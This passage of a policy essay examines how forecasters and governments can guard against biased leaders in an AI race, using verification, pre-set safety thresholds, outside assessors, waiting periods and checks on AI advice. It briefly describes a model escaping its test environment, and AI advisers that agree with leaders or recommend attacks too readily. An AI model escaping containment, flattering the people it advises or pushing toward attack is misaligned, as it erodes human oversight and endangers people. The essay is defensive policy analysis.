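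Forecasters should change the weight they give each model as new evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster starts with a weight of 50 per cent on the biased model, and a leader then rejects a joint pause with strong inspections. If a biased leader would do this 60 per cent of the time and a rational one 20 per cent, the weight on the biased model should rise to 75 per cent. The forecast for a later agreement with strong inspections would then fall from 55 to about 43 per cent. A boastful speech should change the weight much less. If biased leaders would give one 90 per cent of the time and rational leaders 80 per cent, the weight rises only from 50 to 53 per cent.

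Averaging also guards against overconfidence in the forecaster. If the true chance is 55 per cent, a forecast of 55 per cent has an expected Brier score of about 0.25. Someone who trusted only the rational model and said 80 per cent would expect 0.31, and so would someone who trusted only the biased model and said 30 per cent. (Lower scores are better.)

Both models leave things out, such as the chance that a new president might cancel the agreement. If that chance is 15 per cent and unrelated to the other dangers, the forecast falls from 55 per cent to 47. Role-playing could replace some of the guesswork about R and B. Ten groups might act out the agreement with accurate briefings, and ten more with briefings that exaggerate each side's chances of winning.

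### Rules for different failures

Verification helps leaders who mistrust each other but would keep a pause if they knew their rival was keeping it too. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each conclude that they are ahead. A limit on something countable, such as the number of advanced chips in a data centre, would be easier to check than a limit on a model's capabilities. Inspectors could also report only whether each side has kept the limit, because in the founding model of an AI race, learning a rival's exact strength can make competitors less careful.

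Verification does less for overconfident leaders, who in the earlier illustration would refuse a pause even with perfect inspections.

Thresholds fixed in advance are meant to guard against wishful thinking. Suppose the head of an AI company should stop training a model if the risk of losing control of it is above 5 per cent. Tests support an estimate of 8 per cent, but the company has already announced a release date, and its head argues the figure down to 4 per cent. A rule written before training began could have required a pause if the model escaped its test environment even once in 1,000 attempts, which would have left much less to argue about.

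A company head with good judgement gives up some freedom under such a rule, because a threshold set a year earlier may no longer make sense. One solution is to let the company change the threshold only for models it has not yet started to train. The rule may also help such a leader, because a rival that knows when the company will stop has less reason to fear that it will keep going.

Outside assessors help whether leaders are rational or biased. A rational company has private information about its own safeguards and a reason to exaggerate them, as the companies in Intelligence Rising often did. An overconfident company also exaggerates its safeguards, but believes its own claims. If the company and an assessor each miss 30 per cent of serious flaws, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 9 per cent. If the assessor uses the company's own tests, they will make many of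 the same mistakes, and the share they both miss could be close to 30 per cent. An assessor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Since assessors can be overconfident too, they should state probabilities and publish how often they turn out to be right.

Time to deliberate protects against errors in a crisis. Suppose a power grid fails and a president suspects a Chinese AI attack. Retaliating is worth 10 if China is responsible and −50 if it isn't, so the president should retaliate only if at least 83 per cent sure. The evidence supports 60 per cent confidence, but in the first angry hours the president feels 90 per cent sure. A rule that requires a day's investigation before any retaliation gives the anger time to fade and the investigators time to find the real culprit.

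A calm and rational president would usually want that day too, to get better information, unless waiting was itself dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that military AI could leave leaders less time to decide, and that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified. A waiting period is therefore safest when each side's forces could survive an attack, and governments should agree on it before a crisis starts.

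### Would overconfident leaders obey the rules?

The obvious objection is that the leaders who most need such rules will ignore them. A leader who is sure of winning sees no reason to pause. One who trusts their instincts will treat an assessor's warning as timidity, or hold the meeting while the objector is away, as President Carter did.

Overconfidence is a serious problem for any rule that a leader can suspend alone. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so the companies that signed it can stop complying whenever they want. A better rule would stop the risky activity by default. For example, a company's permission to train a larger model could expire unless an assessor renewed it. An overconfident chief executive would then have to persuade the assessor before going ahead.

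Leaders may accept limits before they know who will be ahead, partly because the same limits will bind their rivals and successors. An overconfident leader who expects to win would still refuse, and in a personalist regime nobody may be able to enforce a rule against the leader. But a rule can be worthwhile without stopping every leader. If overconfident leaders ignored it in 60 per cent of dangerous cases, it would still prevent the other 40 per cent.

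### Advice from AI

Leaders and officers already get some of their information from AI. The American military has used a system called Maven to find targets in the war with Iran, and it reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days to get. People who use such systems can rely on them more than their accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that deserves trust, which is called algorithm aversion.

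In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). The cadets identified a target in an imagined military operation, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to error and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

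This is encouraging, but as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that military training was the reason. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, and they had surveyed the public earlier, when people had less experience of AI. Identifying a target also has a right answer that a cadet can learn to check, while a president who asks an AI system whether a rival is bluffing may never find out whether the answer was right.

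More accurate systems won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and its users catch 60 per cent of its errors. They then act on bad advice 4 per cent of the time. If the system improves to 95 per cent but its users relax and catch only 10 per cent of its errors, that figure rises to 4.5 per cent.

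Distrust of automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information.

McDermott worries that AI will magnify human biases because people built it from human material. The evidence she cites is about sexist and other stereotypes, so it doesn't show that AI would exaggerate a leader's chance of winning a war. Payne's results give more direct support, but they come from a game. Rendall and colleagues see the same danger in human training data, though they also think advanced AI might be less prone than people to emotion and faulty reasoning. Both could be true of the same system. It might estimate an enemy's losses better than a general would and still be too quick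 to recommend an attack.

McDermott's point about loyal advisers seems stronger, because personalist leaders may have nobody around them who understands the technology well enough to warn them when an AI system is unreliable. Such leaders could also choose an AI system because it agrees with them, as they do with advisers.

Some precautions take little effort. Officials can write down their own estimate before they see the AI's, as the West Point cadets did, so that they can later check whether its advice made them more accurate. They can also ask separately for the chance that an attack will succeed and the chance that it will fail. If the two answers don't add up to about 100 per cent, officials should not rely on either.
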